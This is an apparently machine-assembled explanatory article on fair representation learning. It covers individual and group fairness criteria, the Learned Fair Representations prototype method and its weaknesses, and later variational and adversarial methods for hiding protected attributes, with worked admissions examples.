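# Fair representation learning and pairwise similarity constraints

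## What a fair representation is meant to achieve

Fair representation learning is a family of machine-learning methods for rewriting data about people before anyone uses the data to make decisions. These methods turn each person's record into a representation, usually a short list of numbers, which should keep what is useful for prediction and drop what would lead a model to treat people unfairly. Lenders, employers, courts and universities train models on data that carry traces of past discrimination, and a model that fits such data well tends to repeat that discrimination. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) proposed the first method of this kind in *Learning Fair Representations*, building on a theory of fair classification that three of them had helped to write two years earlier. Later methods preserve distances between people, or give similar representations to people whom human judges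 consider equally deserving.

### A trusted party and its vendors

Suppose a national application service holds the files of everyone who applies for a doctorate, which include grades, test scores, essays and work history, along with race, gender and age. Departments want models that predict who will do well. The service passes each file x through an encoder f and releases only the result, z = f(x). Each department then trains its own classifier g on these representations and uses g(z) to decide whom to admit.

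In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used "data owner" for the trusted party that holds the data and "vendor" for the party that wants to classify people. Their example was an advertising network that tracked web visitors and sorted them into 66 market segments, which the bank Capital One used to choose which credit card to show. Zemel and colleagues imagined an impartial party or a regulator in the data owner's role, serving many vendors, each with its own objective. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) separated the regulator from the data producer, who must give the regulator guarantees about fairness.

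Fair representation learning is attractive because it separates the work of ensuring fairness from the work of training classifiers. A department that sees only z can treat two applicants differently only if their representations differ, so z limits every classifier trained on it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of vendor that should concern the data owner. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate. *FARE* (2022) describes the goal as preventing even an adversarial vendor from discriminating.

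Real admissions models have not worked this way. Waters and Miikkulainen's *GRADE* describes a system that the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built to help it handle a large number of PhD applications. The system learned from past admissions data to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant, so one department held the data, built the model and made the decisions. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the university said that it used the system from 2013 to 2019 to organise applications and that at least one person evaluated applicants at every stage. It said it dropped the system in early 2020 because it had become hard to maintain. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that the department should never have used it, since people encode their own biases in such systems. If past committees were biased, a model trained to predict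 their decisions would be more accurate if it reproduced their bias.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", which means removing the protected attribute from the data, because a model can often predict it from other attributes. These other attributes are called proxies. A proxy can be a single feature, such as a first name, or a combination of items that look harmless individually, such as a browsing history (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses an applicant's high school as a proxy for race in US admissions, where committees may not consider race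 on its own.

An applicant's essay can serve as a proxy for gender and household income. Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2019), in *AI and Holistic Review*, had access to 283,676 essays by 93,136 Latinx applicants to a selective public university system. Their best model predicted the writer's gender from the words of an essay alone with about 77% accuracy; always guessing the more common gender would have scored 58%. It predicted whether household income was above or below the median with about 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Women used the word "softball" about 41 times as often as men, and applicants from poorer households wrote more about rent and bills. These accuracies are moderate, but each prediction used only one essay, and a simple model that only counted words did almost as well as a neural network.

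Even two numbers can carry information about race. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tested three models that predict law students' first-year grades from an admission test score and college grades. Only one, which its designers had trained to hide race, made predictions that correlated more strongly with academic outcomes than with race.

Language models have made the problem worse, since they can read a whole application. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnicities and two genders. Without names, the models they tested still recovered ethnicity with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of at least 0.925, and gender with at least 0.911. The models inferred ethnicity mainly from languages.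 Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, removed that cue by giving all 620 of their résumés the same language line, and nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. The models were always correct when the remaining text was explicit, but with faint cues the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69%, depending on the model.

It is less clear whether models act on what they can infer. Tan and colleagues found that their 18 models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on suitability scores, with any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants below 0.13 points out of 100. They traced one apparently severe disparity to a test that did not let the model declare a tie. That cannot explain Tan and colleagues' result from Singapore, because their test allowed ties. Both experiments used invented résumés. Still,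 a data owner has to plan for a vendor who would exploit the signal that is plainly in the data.

Deleting the protected attribute can also cause errors that have nothing to do with proxies, because a model sometimes needs to know a person's group to interpret the rest of their data correctly. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority that hires tutors for the SAT, a US college admission test, takes it several times and reports only the best score, and a minority that does none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A model that doesn't know the group will fit the majority, because the majority is larger, and make more mistakes about the minority. The encoder in Zemel and colleagues' method therefore uses the protected attribute during training, which it needs to learn how to hide it.

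### Equal rates and equal errors

One family of fairness criteria, group fairness, requires some statistic to be equal across groups once the departments have made their decisions. Suppose 100 applicants belong to a protected group and 100 do not. If admitted, 30 of the protected applicants and 50 of the others would finish the degree. These proportions, 0.3 and 0.5, are the base rates, which measure how often the true outcome occurs in each group, whatever the department decides.

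Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions. Writing A for the group and Ŷ = 1 for an offer of admission,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

A department that admits 40 of the 100 applicants in each group satisfies parity, while one that admits 30 from one group and 50 from the other misses it by 20 percentage points. But a department that could predict perfectly who would finish the degree would admit 30 and 50. To reach parity, it would have to turn away ten people who would finish and admit ten who would not. This is one of Hardt and colleagues' complaints about parity, and it holds only if finishing the degree is a fair standard for admission. Dwork and colleagues mention a philosophy of affirmative action on which it may not be, because unequal access to resources can leave potential undeveloped.

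Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires that the decision not depend on the group among people with the same true outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that both groups have the same false negative rate (the share of eventual finishers whom the department rejects) and the same false positive rate (the share of non-finishers whom it admits). Suppose the department rejects 20% of finishers and admits 10% of non-finishers in both groups. It then admits 31 protected applicants (24 finishers and 7 non-finishers) and 45 others (40 finishers and 5 non-finishers). This satisfies equalized odds but violates parity, because the groups' admission rates differ by 14 percentage points.

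The conflict between equal error rates and equal admission rates is general. A department admits a share b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR of a group with base rate b, where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If two groups have the same error rates, their admission rates differ by (1 − FNR − FPR) times the difference in their base rates. In this example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal, or if the department admits finishers and non-finishers at the same rate, which would mean its model's decisions give no information about who will finish.

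Parity also permits deliberate discrimination. A department could admit 40 of the strongest applicants from the majority and, from the protected group, deliberately pick 40 of the 70 who would not finish. The admission rates would match, but the protected students would drop out, and the department could cite their record as a reason not to give the group places in future. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy. It can happen without malice. A department that picks protected applicants at random also builds a bad record for them, and Hardt and colleagues point out that a model may do much the same when it has little training data about the group.

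| Rule | Admitted (protected / others) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 30 / 50 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Parity, best candidates | 40 / 40 | 0% / 20% | 14% / 0% |
| Equalized odds | 31 / 45 | 20% / 20% | 10% / 10% |
| Parity, sabotaged | 40 / 40 | 100% / 20% | 57% / 0% |

Equalized odds rules out the sabotage, since the department rejects every protected finisher but only a fifth of the other finishers. But checking this requires knowing who would have finished, and a department never learns that about the people it rejects. Equalized odds also constrains only group averages. The department in the third row rejects six protected applicants who would have finished, and it could choose the six who are over forty without violating the definition. Chouldechova and Roth point out that all such definitions protect the average member of a group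 but guarantee nothing for any particular member.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues started from the individual. Any two people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar treatment. To make this exact they needed a similarity metric d, a function that gives the distance between two people with respect to the task, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are entirely unlike. They also let decisions be random, so that a rule M assigns each person x a distribution M(x) over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of admission. Individual fairness is then a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast outcomes may change as people change:

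D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair x, y.

L is a constant, which Dwork and colleagues set to 1. Using any other value is equivalent to rescaling d. D is a distance between distributions, such as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no decision, total variation is the difference between the two chances of a yes.

For example, two applicants have equal grades from comparable universities, but the first has an extra publication, and the metric puts them 0.1 apart. If a department gives the first a 0.70 chance of admission and the second 0.45, the distance between their outcome distributions is D = ½(|0.70 − 0.45| + |0.30 − 0.55|) = 0.25. This exceeds 0.1, so the department violates the condition. It could comply by raising the second applicant's chance to 0.60. If the metric had put the applicants 0.4 apart, the original chances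 would have met the condition.

A hard cut-off gives two people just either side of the line outcomes at distance 1, however alike they are. Randomizing the decision can avoid this jump by giving similar people similar chances, though an applicant who loses the lottery may not consider it fair.

A rule that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition but is useless to the department. Dwork and colleagues therefore minimise the vendor's expected loss subject to the condition for every pair, which a linear program can do efficiently. The condition suits the split between owner and vendors because, if the data owner's mapping satisfies it, so does anything a vendor computes from the mapping's output alone.

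The individual fairness condition also blocks the sabotage, provided the metric is sound. If a strong protected applicant is 0.05 from a majority applicant who has a 0.90 chance of admission, the department must offer the protected applicant at least 0.85. The condition does not guarantee parity between groups, however. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap in admission rates it allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is roughly the average distance the members of one group would have to move for that group to match the other. If that distance is 0.2, an individually fair department may still admit the groups at rates 20 percentage points apart. For cases where society wants parity anyway, they suggested enforcing it and relaxing the condition between members of different groups, while keeping it within each group.

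### The missing metric and the missing applicants

Everything above assumes that the distance function d is given. Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying this assumption was among the most challenging parts of their framework. They hoped that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, open to public debate. They also asked how few questions an expert panel would need to answer to give a good approximation of the metric. Asking about every pair of 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 questions. Zemel and colleagues objected that the framework partly reduces fairness to the problem of finding a fair distance function.

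Scoring how similar people are is difficult as well as laborious. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) uses the example of test scores in admissions. Retaking the SAT costs money, and African-American students score lower on average for reasons tied to historical subordination. An expert might well judge an African-American applicant to be as deserving as a white applicant with a slightly higher score. Turning that judgement into a number for every pair is much harder, so Lahoti and colleagues ask people only which applicants are equally deserving.

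The other gap is that the linear program does not cover future applicants, because it assigns outcome probabilities only to people in a fixed set. Dwork and colleagues noted the problem of extending a classifier from a sample to everyone, but left it open. An application service cannot re-solve the program each time a new file arrives, because that would change the representations on which departments have already trained their models. It needs a function that it can apply to any file. LFR, Zemel and colleagues' method, learns such a function from examples.

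## Hiding group membership with prototypes

Learned Fair Representations (LFR) describes people by how close they are to a few reference points, which Zemel and colleagues call prototypes. If the application service used ten prototypes, it would replace each applicant's file with ten probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the prototypes until these probabilities are, on average, the same for the protected group as for everyone else. The training objective also favours probabilities that preserve the rest of the file and predict the outcome well.

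Prototypes replaced an earlier design. In the lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), Pitassi and Zemel, two of the method's five inventors, describe that design, in which one model predicted each person's group from the representation while the encoder was trained to make that prediction fail. Training alternated between the two and was unstable. Prototypes make the problem much simpler because each representation is a choice among K prototypes, so hiding the group only requires that both groups be assigned to each prototype equally often.

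### From a file to K probabilities

A prototype has the same features as an applicant, so one can think of it as an invented applicant with a test score, grades and so on. The distance from an applicant x to prototype v_k is a weighted sum of squared differences,

d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_ki)²,

where i runs over the features and α_i is the weight of feature i. The softmax function then turns the distances into probabilities:

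P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)).

Z stands for the prototype a person belongs to. A person is more likely to belong to a nearer prototype. Zemel and colleagues write the probability that person n belongs to prototype k as M_nk.

Suppose files contain only a test score and a grade average, on scales where 0 is average. A strong prototype is at (1, 1), a weak one is at (−1, −1), and both feature weights are 1. An applicant at (0.5, 0) is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 from the strong prototype and 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 from the weak one. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

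Training also learns a separate set of feature weights for each group because, as Dwork and colleagues had pointed out, different qualities can signal promise in different communities. High grades in economics might predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports might predict it in another. On census data, the weights for men and women differed most on whether a person had never married, which counted for more among women.

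Separate weights can give applicants with the same file different probabilities. If the weight on the test score were 0.5 for protected applicants, a protected applicant at (0.5, 0) would have a probability of 0.73 for the strong prototype, while an unprotected applicant with the same file would have 0.88. The service would also need to know every new applicant's group to pick the right weights.

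### The three losses

Training looks for the prototypes, feature weights and prototype scores that minimise

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

L_z is the parity loss. Let M_k⁺ be the average of M_nk over the protected people in the training data, and M_k⁻ the average over everyone else. Then

L_z = Σ_k |M_k⁺ − M_k⁻|,

which is zero when the two groups have the same average probability on every prototype.

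L_x is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real files and the ones LFR rebuilds. LFR rebuilds each file as an average of the prototypes, weighted by the person's probabilities, so x̂_n = Σ_k M_nk v_k. It rebuilds the applicant at (0.5, 0) as 0.88 × (1, 1) + 0.12 × (−1, −1) = (0.76, 0.76), with a squared error of about 0.65. Any average of these two prototypes has equal values for test score and grades, so it cannot match an applicant whose values differ.

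L_y is the prediction error. Each prototype has a score w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's predicted score is the average of these scores, again weighted by the person's probabilities: ŷ_n = Σ_k M_nk w_k. If the strong prototype scores 0.9 and the weak one 0.1, the applicant scores 0.80. L_y is the standard logarithmic loss, so this applicant adds −log 0.80 = 0.22 if they finish the degree and 1.63 if they do not.

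The constants A_z, A_x and A_y set the relative weights of these aims. Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and searched over values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two, also allowing A_z = 0, which removes the parity loss. The constants do not carry over easily from one dataset to another, because L_z can never exceed 2, however many people there are, while L_x and L_y are sums over everyone. The same A_z therefore gives parity less relative weight in a larger dataset, unless the programmer replaces the sums with averages.

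### Equal averages and what a cut-off does to them

Nothing in L_z mentions decisions. Zemel and colleagues wanted it that way, because the service controls the representation and the departments control the decisions. They proved, however, that parity in the assignments carries over to the scores. The average score of the protected group is

(1/N⁺) Σ_n Σ_k M_nk w_k = Σ_k w_k M_k⁺,

where n runs over the N⁺ protected people. For everyone else the same steps give Σ_k w_k M_k⁻. If M_k⁺ = M_k⁻ for every k, the two sums are identical.

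The proof works for any scores w_k, so it covers every department whose score is a weighted sum of the probabilities, whatever outcome the department wants to predict. If parity holds only approximately, the gap in average scores is still at most L_z/2. Both sets of averages add up to one, so the differences M_k⁺ − M_k⁻ sum to zero, and the positive ones add up to L_z/2. Since each w_k lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed that amount. For example, a parity loss of 0.02 keeps the gap within one percentage point.

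A department has to accept or reject each applicant, though, and it usually does so by applying a cut-off, which is not linear. Suppose two protected applicants have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 for prototype 1, two unprotected applicants have 0.9 and 0.3, and prototypes 1 and 2 score 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs of applicants average 0.6 for prototype 1, so with two prototypes the parity loss is zero.

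| Applicant | Probability of prototype 1 | Score | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, A | 0.8 | 0.74 | accept | accept | reject |
| Protected, B | 0.4 | 0.42 | accept | reject | reject |
| Other, C | 0.9 | 0.82 | accept | accept | accept |
| Other, D | 0.3 | 0.34 | reject | reject | reject |

Both groups average 0.58, as the proof requires, but a cut-off of 0.4 accepts both protected applicants and only one of the others, and a cut-off of 0.8 accepts no protected applicants. A cut-off of 0.5 gives equal acceptance rates, but a department that changes its cut-off each year to fit the number of places cannot rely on equal rates.

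Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) make this complaint about much of the field in *Retiring ΔDP*. They distinguish the gap between groups' average scores, a measure they trace to Zemel and colleagues among others, from the gap between acceptance rates at a given cut-off. In one of their examples, the five people in one group score 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, and the six people in another all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts one person from the first group and everyone from the second. They also trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty on the gap in average scores. The average scores for men and women became almost equal, but the distributions still differed.

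As a replacement, they propose the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which is the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. It is zero only if the groups have the same distribution of scores. For the four applicants in the table it is 0.08, because the acceptance rates differ by 50 percentage points, but only for cut-offs between 0.34 and 0.42 or between 0.74 and 0.82. Whether 0.08 is acceptable depends on which cut-offs departments are likely to use.

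### Releasing a prototype or releasing the probabilities

Zemel and colleagues also argue that a small parity loss leaves little mutual information between Z and the group. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. The argument is sound for Z, the single prototype to which a person belongs. Suppose the service draws one prototype at random from each applicant's probabilities and releases only the result. In the example, members of both groups are assigned prototype 1 with an average probability of 0.6, so a department that sees "prototype 1" learns nothing about the group. Any rule it applies, linear or not, will accept both groups at the same expected rate. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) read the guarantee as a statement about what a person's prototype reveals.

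The guarantee does not extend to the probabilities. In the table, the protected applicants have 0.8 and 0.4, and the others have 0.9 and 0.3. A department that sees these numbers could reject exactly the protected applicants by rejecting everyone between 0.35 and 0.85. The parity loss would still be zero, because it compares averages and does not measure the spread around them. Adding prototypes would add more averages to match, but the spread would still go unmeasured. Pitassi and Zemel describe later work that also matches higher-order moments, such as the variance, which would rule out this example.

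Releasing only the draw makes the data less useful. Applicant A has a one in five chance of being assigned to the weaker prototype, and a department cannot distinguish between two people assigned to the same one. The service would also have to draw once and reuse the result, because if it made a new draw for each department, departments could pool their records to estimate the underlying probabilities.

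Accounts of LFR differ on whether it releases a single prototype for each person or the person's probabilities of belonging to each prototype. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, an online teaching text, says the method ends by assigning each person to one prototype at random. Zemel and colleagues used the probabilities when they tested whether their representations could serve a second task. *PrototypeRepresentationLearner*, in the open-source library Fairlearn, also returns the probabilities, according to its documentation. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) thought the 2013 formulation looked discrete and random, but found that the version in AIF360, another open-source toolkit, returned the same continuous values on every call.

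Cerrato and colleagues then tested how well the protected attribute can be predicted from those values. They ran eight methods, including AIF360's version of LFR, on six datasets and applied automated machine learning, which searches through many kinds of model, to each representation. For LFR and the other methods without randomness or coarse rounding, the predictions stayed well above chance at many or all settings of the fairness weight. This does not refute the argument about Z, since AIF360 does not release a draw of Z, but it means that data owners who use the toolkit cannot rely on that argument to conclude that group membership is hidden.

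### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three datasets. German Credit labels 1,000 bank customers as having good or bad credit, and the protected attribute was age. Adult has 45,222 census records. The task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was gender. The third dataset, from the Heritage Health Prize prediction contest, describes 147,473 patients with 1,157 features. The task was to predict whether a patient would spend any time in hospital that year, and the protected attribute was whether the patient was over 65.

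Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods. The first was plain logistic regression, with no attempt at fairness. The second, by Kamiran and Calders, changes some labels in the training data until both groups have the same share of positive labels, and then trains a naive Bayes classifier. The third, by Kamishima and colleagues, adds a penalty for dependence on the protected attribute to logistic regression. Zemel and colleagues tuned each method's settings twice, once to minimise discrimination, defined as the gap between the groups' average predictions, and once to maximise accuracy minus discrimination.

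LFR reached very low discrimination on all three datasets and kept fairly high accuracy. The relabelling method did well on Adult but much worse on the health data. The penalised logistic regression was more reliable, though it did not match LFR overall. Zemel and colleagues found LFR's result surprising because LFR does not minimise discrimination directly. It is less surprising if their predictions were unrounded scores, as Han and colleagues read the measure. In that case, the gap in average scores is at most half the parity loss, so LFR was minimising an upper limit on the discrimination they reported. The comparison shows that this limit held up on new data, but it gives little information about acceptance rates after a cut-off.

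*Learning Fair Representations* tested in two ways whether the representation hid the group. On Adult's test data, men's and women's average probabilities of being assigned to a prototype differed by at most 0.0027, and the gaps on the other datasets were similar. The paper concluded that the representation had lost essentially all information about the protected attribute. In the second test, a predictor trained to guess the group from a weighted sum of the prototype probabilities had accuracy much closer to 50% than a linear predictor that used the original features.

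Neither check could have caught the leak in the four-applicant example. The largest gap there is zero, and the predictor fails because a weighted sum of the probabilities has the same average in both groups, which is also why average scores are equal. By the accuracy measure that Zemel and colleagues used, such a predictor can do no better than always guessing the larger group. With two groups of equal size it scores 50%, while the rule "between 0.35 and 0.85" identifies everyone's group correctly. *FairSplit* (2026) found the same weakness in linear tests of other methods. Linear classifiers guessed the protected attribute with 50–64% accuracy (50% is chance) from image representations designed to suppress it, but a small neural network recovered it in every setting.

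In the transfer test, Zemel and colleagues checked whether one representation could serve several vendors. They removed age from the Adult data, trained LFR to predict income while hiding gender, and then used the resulting probabilities to predict age. Compared with a linear model trained directly on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. So the representation kept information useful for predicting age without being trained to do so, which is what the application service would need. The drop in discrimination is weaker evidence, because the new predictor was also linear and the proof covers all linear predictors, while a vendor might well choose a nonlinear one such as a decision tree.

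Edwards and Storkey reran LFR two years later on Adult and on hospital records of patients with diabetes, where they used race as the protected attribute. On each of five splits of the data, they trained 100 versions of LFR and 100 of their own method, which trains the encoder against a neural network that guesses the group. LFR was sensitive to its settings and starting point and often got stuck during training. With enough attempts it gave good results, but their method achieved a better balance of accuracy and discrimination over most of the range they tried. They also considered their method more flexible. They thought an approach like LFR would be extremely difficult to use on images because it would have to rebuild every picture as a blend of template images.

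### How much individual fairness is left

Zemel and colleagues set out to achieve individual fairness as well as parity, but LFR has no equivalent of Dwork and colleagues' limit on how much the outcomes of two similar people may differ. Zemel and colleagues rely instead on the mapping and the reconstruction error. The mapping applies the same smooth function to all members of a group, so those with similar records get similar probabilities, and the reconstruction error discourages the encoder from discarding what distinguishes one record from another. On all three datasets LFR had the highest consistency, a measure that compares each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours in the data.

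A smooth function can still be very steep. Suppose there is one feature, with prototypes at −1 and 1 and two applicants at −0.1 and 0.1. If the feature's weight is 1, the applicants' probabilities for the upper prototype are 0.40 and 0.60. If the weight is 25, the probabilities are below 0.001 and above 0.999, so two nearly identical people get almost opposite representations. Training sets the weight, and no term in the loss limits it.

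The reconstruction error only loosely limits how far apart two similar files can end up. If two files are 0.1 apart and LFR rebuilds each to within a distance r of the original, the rebuilt files are at most 0.1 + 2r apart. This limit is useful if r is small, but for the applicant at (0.5, 0), whose file LFR rebuilt as (0.76, 0.76), r is about 0.8 and the limit is 1.7. In their lecture, Pitassi and Zemel wrote the full objective with only the parity and prediction terms, although they still listed retaining information about the person as an aim.

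LFR protects similar applicants even less when they belong to different groups, because each group has its own feature weights. The two applicants with identical files, whose probabilities for the strong prototype are 0.73 and 0.88, would score 0.68 and 0.80. Dwork and colleagues' condition would allow this only if the metric placed the two at least 0.12 apart. That distance might be right if the same test score means different things in their two communities. But LFR sets the weights by minimising its three losses, without anyone judging whether the applicants are equally deserving. Zemel and colleagues claimed only to have taken a step towards learning a metric.

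Pursuing several aims at once can also weaken LFR's performance on some of them. *iFair* (2018), which introduced a method built around individual fairness, reports that LFR did worse than its method on accuracy and consistency and better only on statistical parity.

### The inventors' doubt, and LFR's standing since

At the end of their paper, Zemel and colleagues questioned the aim of equal outcomes because base rates sometimes differ. For example, people from one population might be much more likely to succeed at university than people in general. LFR could be adapted to aim for proportions that differ between groups, but this would still be a quota, and they hoped for a more general framework that forced neither equality nor quotas. In a 2019 lecture, Pitassi and Zemel said that parity is a coarse measure, is not about individuals, and may greatly reduce accuracy. *A Primer on Causal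 and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves, under its causal assumptions, that a representation cannot both remove group information and preserve performance when new data follow the same distribution as the training data.

The paper's reputation has nonetheless grown. In 2023 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave it the prize for the most lasting paper from its 2013 meeting. The announcement, *Test-of-Time Award* (2023), credits it with introducing a wider machine-learning community to group and individual fairness and with shaping how researchers judge their tools. Those reasons concern the questions the paper raised, so the method itself may still have been overtaken. Researchers still use LFR as a baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does so for income prediction in Alabama and, unlike the 2013 transfer test, trains two kinds of tree-based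 model on the representations as well as a linear one.

LFR has also become easier to use because Fairlearn now includes an implementation, which the library's *v0.13.0* release notes credit to Tahar Allouche. The release history on piwheels' *fairlearn* page dates that version to October 2025. Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* later fixed how the code handles degenerate values of the protected attribute. By default, Fairlearn uses two prototypes and gives all three losses a weight of 1. Each person's two probabilities add up to one, so the default reduces each person to a single number, and the parity loss only matches that number's average across the groups.

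## How far group membership can be hidden

A data owner who says that a representation hides group membership may mean any of three things. Independence means that the representation z has the same distribution in both groups, so z carries no information about the group. Failed recovery means that a particular classifier, trained to guess the group from z, does no better than chance. Parity means that a particular set of decisions has the same acceptance rate for both groups. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

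### How the three claims relate

Independence implies the other two. If z has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything a department computes from z alone, whether that is a guess at the group or an admission decision. Neither of the other two implies independence. Among the four applicants in the LFR example, a cut-off of 0.5 gave parity even though their probabilities identified everyone's group. Similarly, if one classifier fails to recover the group from z, another might still succeed.

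Guessing and deciding are nevertheless closely linked, because any decision rule can double as a guess. Suppose a department accepts 50% of unprotected applicants and 30% of protected ones. Someone who guesses "unprotected" for everyone accepted and "protected" for everyone rejected will be right about 50% of the unprotected and 70% of the protected. The average of the two, 60%, is the guesser's balanced accuracy, and

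parity gap = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1,

which here is 0.2. The largest gap that any department can produce from z therefore depends on the best possible guesser. If even that guesser has a balanced accuracy of 50%, z is independent of the group and every decision based on it satisfies parity.

Plain accuracy gives no such assurance. Suppose a quarter of 1,000 applicants are protected and the service releases one bit, which is 1 for 60% of protected applicants and 30% of the others. Then 150 protected and 225 unprotected people have a 1, while 100 protected and 525 unprotected have a 0. Most people are unprotected in both cases, so the most accurate guess is always "unprotected", and the bit does not raise accuracy above 75%. Yet a department that admits everyone with a 1 accepts the groups at rates 30 percentage points apart.

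### Matching whole distributions

LFR's parity loss compares only averages, which is why the four applicants could slip past it. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, set out to match the groups' whole distributions. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses a file and a decoder that rebuilds it. In the variational kind, the encoder assigns each person a normal distribution and draws z from it. In its simplest form, training maximises

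E[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z)),

where a is the person's group. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the distance between the person's distribution q and a fixed distribution p(z), which is the same for both groups. Because the decoder receives a separately, z does not need to carry the group, and the penalty makes it costly for z to carry anything unnecessary.

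If the outcome correlates with the group, removing information about the group may also remove most of what predicts the outcome. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a second layer that uses the outcome to guide the representation z, but this puts some information about the group back into z. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other finish their degrees, a representation that predicts finishing also partly predicts the group.

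Their remedy was a further penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

‖ mean of ψ(z) in one group − mean of ψ(z) in the other ‖²,

where ψ(z) is a list of functions of z. If the list contains only z itself, the penalty compares averages, much as LFR does, and is zero for the four applicants. Adding the squared probability of prototype 1 to the list exposes a difference, since its average is 0.40 for the protected applicants and 0.45 for the others. With a suitable infinite list and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Louizos and colleagues approximated such a list with 500 random cosine functions.

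A penalty of exactly zero would establish independence, but training only balances the penalty against the other terms. Louizos and colleagues therefore tested whether a linear classifier and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could guess the protected attribute from the learned representations. On Adult, their version of LFR gave the most accurate predictions and the lowest discrimination, but the forest could still recover the attribute from its representation. The variational method hid the attribute better. On the health data, the forest did better than chance with both methods. Louizos and colleagues also found that releasing a random draw of z, rather than its mean, helped hide the attribute.

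### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey replaced the fixed penalty with an opponent that learns. A neural network called the adversary estimates the probability h(z) that a person belongs to group 1, while the encoder tries to make it fail. Training seeks

min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of αC + βD + γE,

where C is the error in rebuilding the file, E is the error in predicting the outcome, and

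D = E[a log h(z) + (1 − a) log(1 − h(z))],

with the E in this last line standing for an average over people. D rises to 0 if the adversary is certain and always right. If the groups are of equal size and z reveals nothing, the adversary can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, which gives D = log 0.5 = −0.69. The constants α, β and γ set the relative weights. Without C and E, the encoder could win by giving everyone the same representation.

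Training alternates between updating the adversary on one small batch of people and updating the other networks on the next. The encoder gets only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is too good, and an uninformative one if it is too poor. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary or the other networks when either got too far ahead, which sometimes helped, but they gave no guarantee that training converges.

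Madras and colleagues changed what the adversary maximises, because the logarithmic loss can mislead it when one group is much larger. Their objective for parity is

(accuracy on group 0) + (accuracy on group 1) − 1,

which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. By the argument above, the best possible adversary's score is then an upper limit on the parity gap of every later classifier. For equalized odds, the adversary also sees each person's true outcome, and its objective covers each combination of group and outcome separately. Both proofs assume the best possible adversary, while training supplies one network of limited size that is still learning.

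Madras and colleagues tested their encoder on medical records, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They froze the encoder and trained new networks, with no fairness constraint, to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Their method produced fairer predictions than all four alternatives on seven of the ten tasks, as measured by the equalized-odds gap. But the representation was not independent of age. A separate network could still guess the age group from it with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group and 78.7% for a representation trained without any fairness aim.

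### What a new classifier recovers

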